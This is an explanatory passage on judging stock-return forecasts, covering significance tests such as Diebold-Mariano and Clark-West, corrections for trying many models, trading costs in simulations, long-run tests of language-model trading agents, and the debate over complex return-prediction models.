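| When will one stock or index do well? | Correlation over all dates together | Histories with random signs | Size of forecasts, costs |
| Are the stated probabilities right? | Brier score, ranked probability score, pinball loss | Same volatility without a view on direction | Costs |

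## When is an improvement more than luck?

If a model has an RMSE of 49.9 points and the no-change forecast has an RMSE of 50.0, the model may have skill, or the test days may just have suited it. Researchers use significance tests to estimate how often luck alone would produce such a gap. For share returns, these tests need far more data than most studies have. The basic versions also assume that the researcher tried only one model.

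### The Diebold-Mariano test

Diebold and Mariano (1994), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, introduced what has become the standard test for comparing two sets of forecasts. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, describe the usual version, which includes a later correction for small samples. With T forecasts at a horizon of h days, it works as follows:

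1. For each forecast, subtract the model's squared error from the benchmark's. The loss difference d(t) is positive when the model was closer.
2. Average the loss differences to get d̄.
3. Estimate their long-run variance, which counts the covariance γ(j) between loss differences j days apart as well as the ordinary variance γ(0):

   ω² = γ(0) + 2 · [γ(1) + … + γ(h−1)]

4. Divide the average by its standard error:

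   DM = √T · d̄ / ω

5. Multiply the result by √[(T + 1 − 2h + h(h−1)/T) / T] and compare it with a t distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom.

In a long test, the statistic for two equally accurate forecasts falls beyond ±1.96 about 5 percent of the time. The correction in the last step hardly changes the statistic for one-day forecasts, but multiplies it by 0.92 for 20-day forecasts over 250 days.

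Suppose a share rises or falls 1 percent every day and a model always forecasts a rise or fall of 0.1 percent. Let d be the squared error of a no-change forecast minus the model's squared error. When the model gets the direction right, d is 1 − 0.9², or 0.19. When it gets the direction wrong, d is 1 − 1.1², or −0.21. If the model is right on 52 of 100 days, the total is 52 × 0.19 − 48 × 0.21, or −0.2, so it loses to the no-change forecast despite being right more often than not. But each d is about 0.2 in size, so the total has a standard error of about 2, ten times the loss, and 100 days provide almost no evidence about which forecast is better.

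In a test of S&P 500 forecasts, Sitaula and Opitz found no significant difference from no-change. Their figures imply standard errors of 59 and 51 squared points for the two network averages, or about 2 percent of no-change's average squared error. To reach two standard errors in 966 days, a model would have needed an out-of-sample R² of about 4 percent, several times the usual value for daily returns.

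### Overlapping forecasts count for less

The covariances in the third step stop at h − 1 because good forecasts made h or more days apart have no surprises in common. Forecasts made closer together do. If 20-day forecasts change slowly, loss differences j days apart have a correlation of about (20 − j)/20, the share of days that their returns have in common. The variance of the average is then larger than it would be for independent values by a factor of

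1 + 2 × (19/20 + 18/20 + … + 1/20) = 20

Twenty daily forecasts therefore contain only about as much information as one independent forecast. If a researcher treats the days as independent and gets a statistic of 2.0, the correct value is 2.0/√20, or about 0.45. When the forecasts change quickly from day to day, the loss differences are less correlated, so each forecast adds more information.

Loss differences between one-day forecasts can be correlated even though the forecasts don't overlap, because turbulent days cluster. Harvey and colleagues note that this correlation requires including covariances at lags longer than h − 1, where h is the forecast horizon.

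Long horizons and short tests can also make the formula fail. Estimated covariances are noisy, and their sum can be negative, which leaves no standard error to divide by. In simulations of six-step-ahead forecasts by Harvey and colleagues, this happened more than 40 percent of the time with eight forecasts, about 20 percent with 16, and rarely with 64. Diebold and Mariano had suggested treating a negative estimate as zero, but in a two-sided test this makes every such case significant. Harvey and colleagues got the best results for multi-step forecasts from a version by Coroneo and Iacone, whose variance estimate can't be negative. The problem can easily arise with share returns, because forecasting one-year returns every month for two years gives only 24 forecasts with a horizon of 12 months.

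### The Clark-West adjustment

Many return models contain their benchmark as a special case. The regression r = a + b · x, where x might be the dividend yield, becomes a constant forecast if b is zero. If x is useless, the true b is zero, but the estimate from a limited history almost never is. This estimation error adds noise to the regression's forecasts and makes its expected squared error higher than the benchmark's. A researcher testing whether x contains any information should therefore not expect equal errors when it contains none.

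Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, correct for this by adding back the squared difference between the two forecasts. With f_b for the benchmark's forecast and f for the model's, they calculate for each day

c = (r − f_b)² − [(r − f)² − (f_b − f)²]

The researcher averages c and divides the average by its standard error. When forecasts overlap, the standard error has to allow for serial correlation. The test is one-sided, so a result above 1.645 is significant at the 5 percent level.

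Clark and West ran 48 sets of simulations in which the larger model's extra inputs were useless. A test at the 10 percent level should find a gain in 10 percent of such cases. The typical rate was about 8 percent with the adjustment but below 1 percent without it, so the unadjusted test was far too strict for this question.

Against a zero-return benchmark, f_b is zero and the formula shrinks to

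c = r² − (r − f)² + f² = 2rf

The Diebold-Mariano loss difference is 2rf − f², so the two tests differ only by the penalty f². In the 100-day example, 2rf is 0.2 on each right day and −0.2 on each wrong one. These values add up to +0.8, compared with −0.2 for the Diebold-Mariano test.

A table can contain a negative out-of-sample R² next to a significant Clark-West result without contradiction. The Clark-West test checks whether the signal has any predictive content, while the Diebold-Mariano test checks whether the forecasts as issued were more accurate. Clark and West point out that their statistic can also test whether mixing some of the model's forecast into the benchmark would reduce the error. Someone with a significant result still has to estimate how much to mix in.

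A positive average of 2rf doesn't always come from good timing. If returns are positive on average, a constant positive forecast will eventually pass the test, given enough data. In Nau's monthly S&P 500 data, forecasting the same rise in all 714 months would have produced a Clark-West statistic of about 3.6 against a forecast of zero. This is another reason to use the historical mean as the benchmark for an index at long horizons.

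### Six, 16 or 25 years

How many days does a forecaster with real skill need to show a result of two standard errors? Assume that daily returns are independent and normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and that the forecasts have a correlation of ρ with them. Assume also that the forecasts are scaled to minimise squared error, so their standard deviation is ρσ.

For Clark-West, the average of 2rf is 2ρ²σ². Its daily standard deviation is about 2 × σ × ρσ, or 2ρσ². The expected statistic is the ratio of the two, multiplied by √T:

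√T · 2ρ²σ² / (2ρσ²) = ρ√T

This equals 2 when T = 4/ρ².

If the correlation ρ between forecast and actual returns is small, the arcsine formula puts directional accuracy at about ½ + ρ/π. With T independent forecasts, the standard error of a proportion near one half is 1/(2√T), so the expected test statistic against an accuracy of one half is about 2ρ√T/π. For positive ρ, this reaches 2, roughly the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level, when T = π²/ρ².

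In the Diebold-Mariano test, the penalty f² averages ρ²σ². This halves the expected gain but hardly changes the daily variation, so the expected statistic is ρ√T/2, which equals 2 when T = 16/ρ².

| Correlation | Clark-West | Directional accuracy | Diebold-Mariano |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10,000 days (40 years) | 24,700 days (98 years) | 40,000 days (159 years) |
| 0.05 | 1,600 days (6 years) | 3,950 days (16 years) | 6,400 days (25 years) |
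| 0.10 | 400 days (1.6 years) | 990 days (4 years) | 1,600 days (6 years) |

With these numbers of days, the expected statistic is only 2, so a forecaster with real skill would still fall below 2 about half the time. Raising the chance of reaching 2 to 80 percent takes about twice as many days.

The number of days the Diebold-Mariano test requires depends on the size of the forecasts. If a forecaster multiplies every forecast by c, the expected statistic becomes ρ√T · (1 − c/2). Halving the forecasts keeps three quarters of the gain in accuracy but reduces the requirement at ρ = 0.05 from 6,400 days to about 2,840, so forecasters who want to prove their skill with this test have a good reason to shrink their forecasts. Doubling the forecasts removes the gain, and then no amount of data would help.

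Real returns have fatter tails than the normal distribution, mainly because calm and turbulent periods alternate. If forecasts are also larger in turbulent periods, a few days dominate the average of 2rf. Suppose returns divided by the day's volatility are normal, forecasts are proportional to that volatility, and ρ is constant. Clark-West and Diebold-Mariano then need one third of the kurtosis times as many days, where kurtosis is a measure of fat tails that equals 3 for a normal distribution. With a kurtosis of 9, Clark-West needs 4,800 days instead of 1,600. Directional accuracy still needs 3,950, because every day counts equally however far prices moved. Dividing both returns and forecasts by a volatility estimate made beforehand would recover much of the lost precision.

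Changing markets can make an improvement even harder to detect. Suppose the correlation is 0.05 in half of all years and zero in the rest, but the forecaster issues forecasts of the same size throughout. The average of 2rf halves, so the Clark-West test needs four times as many days, or 6,400. The expected Diebold-Mariano gain falls to zero because the losses in years with no correlation cancel the gains in the other years.

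Forecasting many stocks can shorten the time needed to collect enough observations. If the returns of 100 stocks were independent, 1,600 observations would take 16 days. Real stocks move together, so the researcher should average the loss differences across all stocks on each date, then run the test on those daily averages. If the goal is to rank stocks, subtracting the day's average return from each stock's return removes the largest common move and makes the observations closer to independent.

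### The best of a hundred

All of this applies to a single model that the researcher chose before looking at the test data. Usually researchers try many models and report the best.

Take strategies with no skill, whose average return above the safe rate is zero. After one year of about 252 trading days, the estimated daily average has a standard error of σ/√252. Annualising the Sharpe ratio multiplies it by √252, so the estimated annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1. The largest of 100 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.5. The best of 100 useless strategies will therefore have an annual Sharpe ratio of about 2.5, which most investors would be delighted to see. More history helps, because the standard error falls with the square root of the number of years:

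| Strategies tried | Expected best after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

With five years of data, about 50 attempts are enough to produce an expected best Sharpe ratio of 1 by luck alone. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) used this relation in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* to define a minimum backtest length, the shortest history that justifies a given number of attempts.

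Significance tests can also mislead when they are applied to the best of several models. If ten independent models have no skill, there is a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one reaches a p-value of 0.05 or lower. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* describes a correction that uses this probability as the best model's p-value and converts it into a lower Sharpe ratio. A Sharpe ratio of 1.96 after one year has a p-value of 0.05 if only one model was tested. If that model was the best of ten, the p-value rises to 0.40, which corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of 0.84.

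That calculation assumes the attempts are independent. Ten versions of one network with slightly different settings make nearly the same forecasts, so the chance that at least one does well by luck is smaller than it would be for ten independent models. Correcting for ten independent attempts would then be too strict and could hide real skill.

### White's Reality Check and Hansen's SPA test

The econometrician Halbert White solved this by letting the data show how closely the attempts resemble each other. The input to his Reality Check is a table with one row for each day and one column for each model tried, containing the model's loss difference or excess return relative to the benchmark. The output is a p-value for the claim that the best model truly beats the benchmark. The steps are:

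1. Average each column, and multiply the largest average by √T to get V.
2. Create an artificial history by drawing days at random, with replacement. Use the same days for every model, and draw them in blocks if neighbouring days are correlated.
3. Average each column of the artificial history and subtract that column's average in the real data, which removes any real advantage. Multiply the largest result by √T.
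4. Repeat this 1,000 times or more. The p-value is the share of artificial results that exceed V.

If the table contains 100 copies of one model, the largest artificial result among them is the same as for a single copy, so the copies don't make the test stricter. The largest artificial result is usually much higher when the columns are unrelated, and the best model then needs a larger improvement to pass.

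The subtraction in the third step has a drawback, because it treats even a terrible model as if it were as good as the benchmark. Suppose one model has a t-statistic of 2.5, which on its own gives a one-sided p-value of 0.006. If the researcher adds 99 independent models that do far worse than the benchmark but have equally variable results, the first model's p-value in the Reality Check rises to about 0.46.

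Peter Hansen's test for superior predictive ability (SPA) also computes a p-value from the same table. It divides each model's average by its standard error, so one very erratic model can't dominate, and it largely ignores models clearly worse than the benchmark. In the example, the p-value would return to nearly 0.006.

Upadhyay applied the SPA test to the main analysis of pretrained models, which covered 60 combinations of model, input and horizon in each of the two futures markets. The test used 1,000 artificial histories, each made up of randomly drawn trading days. The p-value was 1.000 in both markets because no combination showed even an apparent gain.

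### The probability of backtest overfitting

A researcher may also want to know whether it is sensible to choose the model that performed best in the past. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) assesses this with combinatorially symmetric cross-validation. The input is again a table with one column per version tried, usually containing daily profits. For forecasts, the table could contain reductions in squared error relative to a no-change forecast.

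The researcher divides the days into an even number of blocks, then assigns half to a selection set and half to a check set, in every possible way. Four blocks give six splits. The free software function *pbo*, from fynance, uses 16 blocks by default, which give 12,870 splits. For each split, the researcher finds the version that did best in the selection set and looks up its rank in the check set. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of splits in which that version ranks below the median in the check set.

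If none of the versions has skill, the winner's later rank is random, so the expected result is 50 percent. If one version is truly better than the rest, the result should be near zero. The same splits also show how often the winner lost money in the check set and how far its performance dropped.

The measure depends only on ranks, so the rule taught in the course material *Backtesting and Validation*, to reject anything above 5 percent, is too simple. Ten equally good strategies will give about 50 percent because luck decides which one comes first, although an investor would do well with any of them. Ten bad strategies can give a result near zero if one of them is reliably the least bad.

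Murphy and Gebbie (2019), in *Learning the dynamics of technical trading strategies*, combined a large number of trading rules on South African shares and reported a 1.4 percent probability of overfitting for daily trading. But the combined strategy, which made money before trading costs, steadily lost money after them. The 1.4 percent is also hard to compare with other studies because they calculated it from 30 separate 60-day periods of one strategy, not from competing versions tested on the same days. It therefore does not measure the risk of choosing the luckiest version.

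### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct a single reported Sharpe ratio for the number of attempts and for returns that are not normally distributed. The calculation needs only a few summary figures, which fynance's *deflated_sharpe_ratio* function lists as its inputs:

- the selected strategy's Sharpe ratio per period, not annualised;
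- the number of returns;
- their skewness and kurtosis;
- the number of strategies tried;
- the variance of the Sharpe ratios across those strategies.

The last two determine S₀, the best Sharpe ratio to expect from luck. With S for the observed ratio, T for the number of returns, g for their skewness, k for their kurtosis and Φ for the normal distribution function, the output is

DSR = Φ( (S − S₀) · √(T − 1) / √[1 − g·S + (k − 1)·S²/4] )

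Suppose a strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 after 252 days, which is a daily ratio of 2.5/√252, or 0.158. If it was the only attempt, S₀ is zero and the result is 99.3 percent for normal returns. If it was the best of 100 independent attempts without skill, S₀ is also about 0.158 and the result is about 50 percent. The shape of the returns matters much less here. With one attempt, a skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 10 would lower the result only to 98.8 percent.

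The units are easy to get wrong. The fynance function assumes a variance of 1 across attempts unless the user enters another value. For daily Sharpe ratios from one year of data, the variance is closer to 1/252, so leaving the default in place would make almost any strategy look worthless.

*Backtesting and Validation* calls the 99.3 percent a "selection-adjusted probability of genuine skill", which is too strong. The figure means that a single strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of zero would do worse than this one 99.3 percent of the time. The probability that this strategy has skill also depends on how common skill is among such strategies. If only one in 1,000 has skill, most strategies that score 99.3 percent still do so by luck.

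### Best runs and worn-out test data

Every training run of a neural network counts as an attempt, so it is easy to make many attempts without noticing. Sitaula and Opitz's best single-layer LSTM had an average RMSE of 54.06 points over 30 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.56. If the runs were roughly normally distributed, the best of 30 would on average be 2.04 standard deviations below the mean, at about 52.9. The no-change forecast's RMSE was 53.16, so a paper that reported only the best run would probably claim an improvement even though the network is worse than no-change on average.

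Choosing the run with the lowest error on validation data avoids this, as does averaging the forecasts of all runs or reporting the mean and spread. But 30 runs on the same test days are not 30 independent tests. Sitaula and Opitz's results imply a standard error from the test days of about 0.55 RMSE points for the averaged LSTM, and training more networks would not reduce it.

A whole research field can overuse a test period in the same way. Suppose 200 teams each test one useless model on the S&P 500 from 2015 to 2024. About ten will find a significant result at the 5 percent level, and those ten are the most likely to publish. Later teams then start from the published designs and test them on the same years, where they work again because the data include the same lucky days. *Backtesting and Validation* cites a 2016 study in which Harvey, Liu and Zhu concluded that the usual threshold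 of two standard errors is too lenient for new explanations of share returns, because researchers have already proposed so many.

Researchers can limit their own freedom by preregistering a study, which means fixing the models, measures and success criteria before they see the test results. Upadhyay froze a plan on 2 November 2026 and locked the main tests early on 4 November, about five hours before opening the main test data. He stored a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. No outside registry held the plan, so readers have to trust the times he recorded. The prices were also already known when he wrote the plan, although the last test period came after the release of every model.

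Kronos's daily forecasts for the Nasdaq-100 had a correlation of 0.116 with the next day's return and a p-value of 0.015, which many papers would present as a discovery. But his plan also required the trading profit to exceed 95 percent of the profits from trading in random directions. That threshold was $16,219 and the forecasts earned less than a third of it, so the hypothesis failed. On S&P 500 futures, the same method had a correlation of 0.228 over 136 days in 2026, with a p-value of 0.004, and it also passed the profit test. But the plan had named the Nasdaq-100 as the deciding market, and the S&P 500 correlation over the previous 332 days was only 0.034. The 2026 result is a good reason to run a new test on S&P 500 futures before trading on the forecasts.

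### Attempts that nobody reported

The Reality Check, the SPA test and the probability of backtest overfitting require the results of every model tried, and the deflated Sharpe ratio requires the number of models. Nobody can supply this information completely, because researchers forget the versions they abandoned after a glance at a chart and seldom learn about other teams' failures. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* asks whether analysts should be penalized for each other's looks at the same data, and whether anyone can approach financial history without already knowing it. A researcher who adds a volatility index to the inputs because they remember March 2020 has already used that month's data, but there is no obvious way to count this as a number of attempts.

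A rough count of attempts is still useful, because the expected best result grows slowly as attempts increase. Going from 100 to 1,000 attempts raises the expected best Sharpe ratio after one year from 2.5 to 3.2, so a count that is wrong by a factor of ten still gives a fair idea of the ratio to beat. Within one project, software can record every run automatically, so at least the count doesn't depend on memory.

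Readers can also estimate how many attempts it would take to produce a result by luck. For independent models without skill, the chance that the best one reaches two standard errors passes 50 percent at about 30 attempts. For three standard errors it takes about 510 attempts, and for four about 22,000. A result of two standard errors deserves little confidence if the team could train 30 networks in an afternoon. At four standard errors, unreported attempts are an unlikely explanation, and a data error or a leak is more likely.

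The best way to rule out a lucky selection is to collect new data. If a researcher chooses one model today and records its forecasts over the next year, the number of models tried beforehand no longer matters, because the model could not have been chosen for its luck on days that had not happened yet. The sample sizes above still apply, so a year will be enough only for a very strong signal. The researcher also has to store the forecasts where others can see all of them. Someone who privately stores forecasts from 100 models and later publishes only the best can again expect a Sharpe ratio of 2.5, even if none of the models has any skill.

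## Does a profitable trading simulation prove forecasting skill?

A trading simulation buys and sells at past prices according to the forecasts and adds up the profit. This shows whether someone could have earned money from the forecasts, which error measures can't show. But a rising market or a lucky choice of stocks can produce a profit without any forecasting skill, and trading costs can turn correct forecasts into a loss.

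### The case for judging forecasts by money

In 1991 the economists Gordon Leitch and Ernest Tanner asked why companies pay for professional interest rate forecasts when naive forecasts often have errors about as small. They found that RMSE and similar measures were only weakly related to the profits from trading on the forecasts, and that directional accuracy was a better guide to profit. For example, if a share rises 1 percent, a forecast of a 0.1 percent fall is off by 1.1 percentage points and a forecast of a 3 percent rise is off by 2, but only the second would have led a trader to buy.

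*A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) argues from a hedge fund's perspective that error measures should be secondary to profit, the Sharpe ratio, the largest fall from a peak, the amount of trading, and capacity. Capacity is how much money a strategy can manage before its own trades worsen the prices it gets.

Campbell and Thompson, who defended equity premium forecasts in 2008, also worked out how much a small R² is worth to an investor. Write the market's monthly return above the safe rate as μ + x + e, where μ is the average, x is the part a forecaster can predict and e is the rest. Let S be the monthly Sharpe ratio of simply holding the market. The investor puts a share of wealth into stocks equal to the expected return divided by γ times the variance, where γ measures dislike of risk. The average return earned above the safe rate is then

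S² / γ without the forecast, and (S² + R²) / [γ(1 − R²)] with it

The proportional gain is therefore

R² / (1 − R²) × (1 + S²) / S²

With an R² of 0.5 percent and an S² of 0.012, this is 0.00503 × 84.3, or about 42 percent. The same R² lowers the RMSE by only 0.25 percent.

The 42 percent increase in return overstates the benefit, because the investor also takes more risk. The variance of the portfolio rises by about 42 percent too, so the annual Sharpe ratio rises from 0.38 to 0.45. The investor must also change the share of wealth in stocks constantly to get this gain. The standard deviation of that share is about 65 percent of its average, so an investor who averages 60 percent in stocks would often hold as little as 21 percent or as much as 99. The formula leaves out the cost of that trading and assumes that the investor knows exactly how reliable the forecast is.

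### What a simulation adds to the forecast

Returns in a trading simulation often depend more on how much of the money is in stocks than on the forecasts. In 2022 a fund that tracks the S&P 500 lost 18.6 percent, and all six language models in Wang's benchmark lost less on average. They kept only 44 percent of their money in stocks on an average day, so they would have lost less even if they had picked stocks at random. Adding one prompt rule to hold 30 percent cash in uncertain markets cut the share of money GPT-5.6 Luna held in stocks by 30.3 percentage points. The portfolio's largest fall from a peak shrank by 9.4 points, although the model's ability to forecast had not changed.

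Position size can also determine the result. Zhang and Zhang describe an experiment in which people saw the next day's *Wall Street Journal* front page before betting on the S&P 500. They got the direction right 51.5 percent of the time, but about 45 percent of them lost money and 16 percent went bust. Suppose someone wins 51.5 percent of even-money bets. If they stake 3 percent of their money each time, they will typically have gained about 5 percent after 100 bets. If they stake 20 percent, they will typically have lost 76 percent, even though every bet has a positive expected profit.

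Trading costs depend on how often the forecasts change. Suppose a share has a daily volatility of 2 percent and a model's forecasts have a correlation of 0.05 with the share's daily returns. Suppose also that the forecasts match the average return that follows them, so the share rises 0.1 percent on average after a forecast of 0.1 percent. A trader who buys after every positive forecast and bets on a fall after every negative forecast earns about 0.08 percent a day, or 20 percent a year, before costs.

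If each day's forecast is unrelated to the last, its sign changes on half of all days. Each change means closing the position and opening one of the same size in the opposite direction, so on average the trader trades an amount equal to the whole position every day. At a cost of 0.1 percent of the amount traded, that comes to 25 percent a year, and the strategy loses about 5 percent. Acting only on strong forecasts barely helps. Opening and closing a position costs 0.2 percent, so only forecasts of a larger move are worth a trade. They occur on about 11 days a year and leave a total profit of about 0.4 percent.

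Equally accurate forecasts that change sign only every 20 days would cost 0.01 percent a day to follow and leave a profit of about 18 percent a year. Costs can therefore reverse the ranking of two strategies. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) makes this point about language-model traders, which researchers often test as if every order were filled completely at the closing price. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) sets costs to zero to measure the quality of signals separately from the amount of trading. That is reasonable for comparing signals, but an investor could not expect to earn the resulting profits.

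A trading cost of 0.1 percent is realistic for smaller companies. Zhang and Zhang measured the extra cost of trading the roughly 2,000 shares in the Russell 2000 index over only five days, and found a median of 0.1 percent and a mean of 0.2 percent. They also cite a strategy based on news headlines that became unprofitable at a cost of 0.2 percent. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026) cites a reproduction of the TradingAgents system, in which several language models play different roles in a trading firm. The reproduction's Sharpe ratio over one year on five stocks was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after. The standard error of a one-year Sharpe ratio is about 1, so neither figure is evidence of skill.

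Large orders also move the price against the buyer. Wang models this price impact as the share's daily volatility multiplied by the square root of the order's size as a fraction of daily trading volume. For a share with 2 percent daily volatility, an order for 1 percent of the day's volume costs an extra 0.2 percent, and an order a quarter as large costs an extra 0.1 percent. The results of a simulation that starts with $100,000 are therefore a poor guide to what a billion-dollar fund could earn. A trader who bets on a fall must also borrow the shares. A borrowing fee of 3 percent a year would cost the trader in the example another 1.5 percent a year, because half the positions are bets on a fall.

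### Comparisons that separate skill from exposure

Researchers usually compare a strategy's simulated profit with the profit from buying and holding the same shares. That benchmark is easy to beat in a falling market by holding cash and hard to beat in a rising one, so a strategy that averaged 50 percent in stocks should also be compared with a constant mix of half stocks and half cash.

Comparing the strategy with random signals is a more demanding test. The researcher keeps the trading rule, the costs and the number of trades, but randomises the dates or the stocks, then checks how many random versions earn more than the real one. The test measures skill only in the part that was randomised. Wang replaced each holding with a random share from the same industry and left the days and amounts unchanged, which tests the choice of stocks but not the timing. On average, the models' returns ranked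 at the 48th percentile of these random portfolios.

Researchers can also subtract the return that well-known sources of risk explain. Wang used a regression of this form, with all returns measured above or relative to a benchmark:

strategy return = α + β₁ · market + β₂ · size + β₃ · growth + β₄ · momentum + e

Size is the return of small-company stocks minus that of large-company stocks, growth is the return of the Nasdaq-100 minus that of the S&P 500, and momentum is the return of recent winners minus that of recent losers. Alpha (α) is the average return left after subtracting the part explained by the factors. An investor could have earned the explained part by holding a few cheap funds in fixed proportions.

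Whether alpha is positive depends on which factors the regression includes, and alpha is hard to measure precisely. In Wang's runs of about a year, its standard error was typically 7.2 percent a year. With that much noise, it would take about 13 years of data for a true alpha of 4 percent a year to reach two standard errors.

### Language-model traders over 20 years

Several language-model trading systems looked impressive in short tests. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* that the tests of two such systems each lasted six months. The test of FinMem, which gives the model a memory of past events, covered five stocks. The test of FinAgent, which adds tools and several kinds of data, covered six.

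Li and colleagues built FINSABER, a test system that repeats such experiments with commissions, more stocks and more years. They began with the original period, October 2022 to April 2023. FinMem's reported Sharpe ratio on Tesla was 2.68, but their reruns gave 0.93 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.40 with GPT-4o. Both still beat the −0.34 from holding Tesla. On Microsoft, the two reruns gave −0.55 and 0.79, both below the 0.97 from holding the share.

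They then ran a wider test on S&P 500 companies from 2004 to 2024. They chose stocks from the index's membership at the time and included companies that later left the exchange. The table shows results for five stocks picked at random and for stocks picked for strong past returns. Each figure is an average over individual stocks and test windows.

| Strategy | Random stocks: annual return | Sharpe ratio | Past winners: annual return | Sharpe ratio |
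|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 6.7% | 0.32 | 9.9% | 0.38 |
| ARIMA forecasts | 6.9% | 0.26 | 13.3% | 0.54 |
| FinMem | −0.1% | −0.25 | 3.6% | 0.03 |
| FinAgent | 4.5% | 0.09 | 14.0% | 0.10 |

FinAgent had the highest return on past winners but a low average Sharpe ratio. Its average return and volatility suggest a higher ratio, about 0.36, so a few very good windows probably raised the average return. Its alpha on these stocks was 6.6 percent a year, with a p-value of 0.35. This is not evidence of skill, but the implied standard error of about 7 percent is too large to rule skill out. The models' training data may also have covered many of the test years, which should have helped them.

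Li and colleagues conclude that the language models are too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones. The evidence on falling markets is weak because it comes from 2008 alone. They count a year as a bear market only if the S&P 500 fell at least 20 percent, and 2022 narrowly missed that threshold. Wang's models, which are newer, held a lot of cash in 2022. In 2020, however, they had 69 percent of their portfolios in stocks at the market's peak and 14 percent at its low, so they sold during the crash and missed much of the recovery.

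Like FINSABER, Wang's 2026 benchmark found that the models lacked forecasting skill. In the median run, exposure to the market and the other three factors accounted for 78 percent of the return. The average alpha over 91 runs was −2.3 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from −4.7 to 0.1. A simple trend-following rule earned 67.4 percent in 2020, more than any of the models.

In the most direct test of whether news helped, Wang ran two of the models again without headlines, and again with headlines about other companies. Returns changed by −0.3 and −2.2 percentage points on average, and both intervals included zero. The correct headlines did not measurably improve returns, even though news was the stated reason for 29 percent of the models' original decisions. The intervals extend several percentage points on either side of the estimates, so a small benefit is still possible.

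### A negative R² and a positive Sharpe ratio

Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, defend models with far more parameters than observations. They forecast the monthly return of the American stock market from 15 variables, such as dividend yields and interest rates. They created more inputs by taking random weighted sums of the 15 variables and applying a sine function to each sum. They then fitted models with up to 12,000 of these inputs to 12 months of data at a time.

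Forecasts that are too large can have a negative R² and still make money. If a strategy invests an amount proportional to the forecast f, its average profit is proportional to the average of f · r, where r is the market's return. The strategy is therefore profitable whenever that average is positive.

*The Virtue of Complexity* (Kelly, 2025) explains why adding inputs might help. As the number of inputs approaches the number of observations, the regression fits the training data exactly but with extreme coefficients, and out-of-sample R² collapses. Beyond that point, many sets of coefficients fit exactly, and the method uses the one with the smallest coefficients, which makes the forecasts steadier. The extra inputs can also approximate the true relation better, so in theory the strategy's expected return keeps rising with complexity. On data from 1926 to 2020, the strategy had an annual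 Sharpe ratio of about 0.4 and an alpha with a t-statistic of 2.9.

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, accepts that the strategy made money but argues that the model learned nothing from its 12 months of data. With more inputs than observations, the forecast is always a weighted average of the 12 past returns. The weights depend on how closely each past month's variables resemble today's, using a similarity score of

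exp(−2d²)

where d is the distance between the two sets of variables. A month at distance 0.5 scores 0.61, and one at distance 1.2 scores 0.06. Variables such as the dividend yield change slowly, so the most similar months are usually the latest ones. The model therefore tends to buy after recent rises, which is a momentum rule. When the variables are volatile, all the past months look different from today and the positions shrink.

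Nagel built a simple rule with the same two features. It gives the latest month's return a weight of 12/78, the one before it 11/78 and so on down to 1/78, then divides the sum by the recent variance of the 15 variables. Adding this rule to the regression as a factor reduced the complex model's alpha by about two thirds and its t-statistic from 2.42 to 0.95. (Nagel's first figure is below 2.9 partly because he did not rescale the returns.)

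He also ran the model on two kinds of artificial data. In one, he added random movements to the market's returns so that rises tended to precede falls. In the other, he randomly reversed the signs of the shocks to the 15 variables, which removes much of their predictive content but keeps how slowly they change and how volatile they are. The table shows the information ratio, which is alpha divided by the volatility that the market does not explain.

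| Data | Complex model | Simple momentum rule |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Returns that tend to reverse | −0.19 | −0.43 |
| Scrambled variables | 0.23 | 0.39 |

A model that learned from the data should have stopped buying after rises when rises began to precede falls, and should have done much worse with scrambled variables, but this one did neither. The evidence is limited because the loss on reversing returns was not quite significant at the 5 percent level and the scrambled variables still contain information about volatility. Nagel also found that almost all of the strategy's gains came before the 1970s.

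Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reply that the recent challenges have little bearing on the original theory or findings. They discuss how complex models can learn from small samples and how choosing small coefficients limits a model's effective complexity. In one of their tests, as Nagel describes it, they replaced the variables with artificial ones that changed just as slowly, and the strategy stopped working. Nagel objects that the artificial variables had constant volatility, which removed the feature that made his simple rule profitable. When he used scrambled variables that kept this feature, the strategy still worked.

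Nagel's tests make a strong case against learning from 12 months of data, but they don't refute complex models in general. He agrees that many inputs can help when the model has suitable limits and enough data. He notes that models that choose among individual shares did substantially better with 360 months of training data than with 12, which suggests real learning. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) estimates a lower bound on how predictable returns are, beyond what a fitted model captures. A high bound would justify more research, but investors can't trade on patterns their models haven't learned.

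### How much of the profit survives

Developers often choose a strategy's settings to maximise its past Sharpe ratio. The deflated Sharpe ratio corrects for the number of separate strategies they tried. Paulsen and Söhl (2017), in *Noise Fit, Estimation Error and a Sharpe Information Criterion*, correct for parameters fitted on the same data. If k parameters maximise the Sharpe ratio over T years and the result is S, the ratio to expect on new data is

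S − k / (T · S)

With five parameters and ten years of data, the correction reduces a ratio of 1.0 to 0.5 and a ratio of 0.7 to about zero. It assumes that the market stays the same and that the parameters affect returns roughly linearly.

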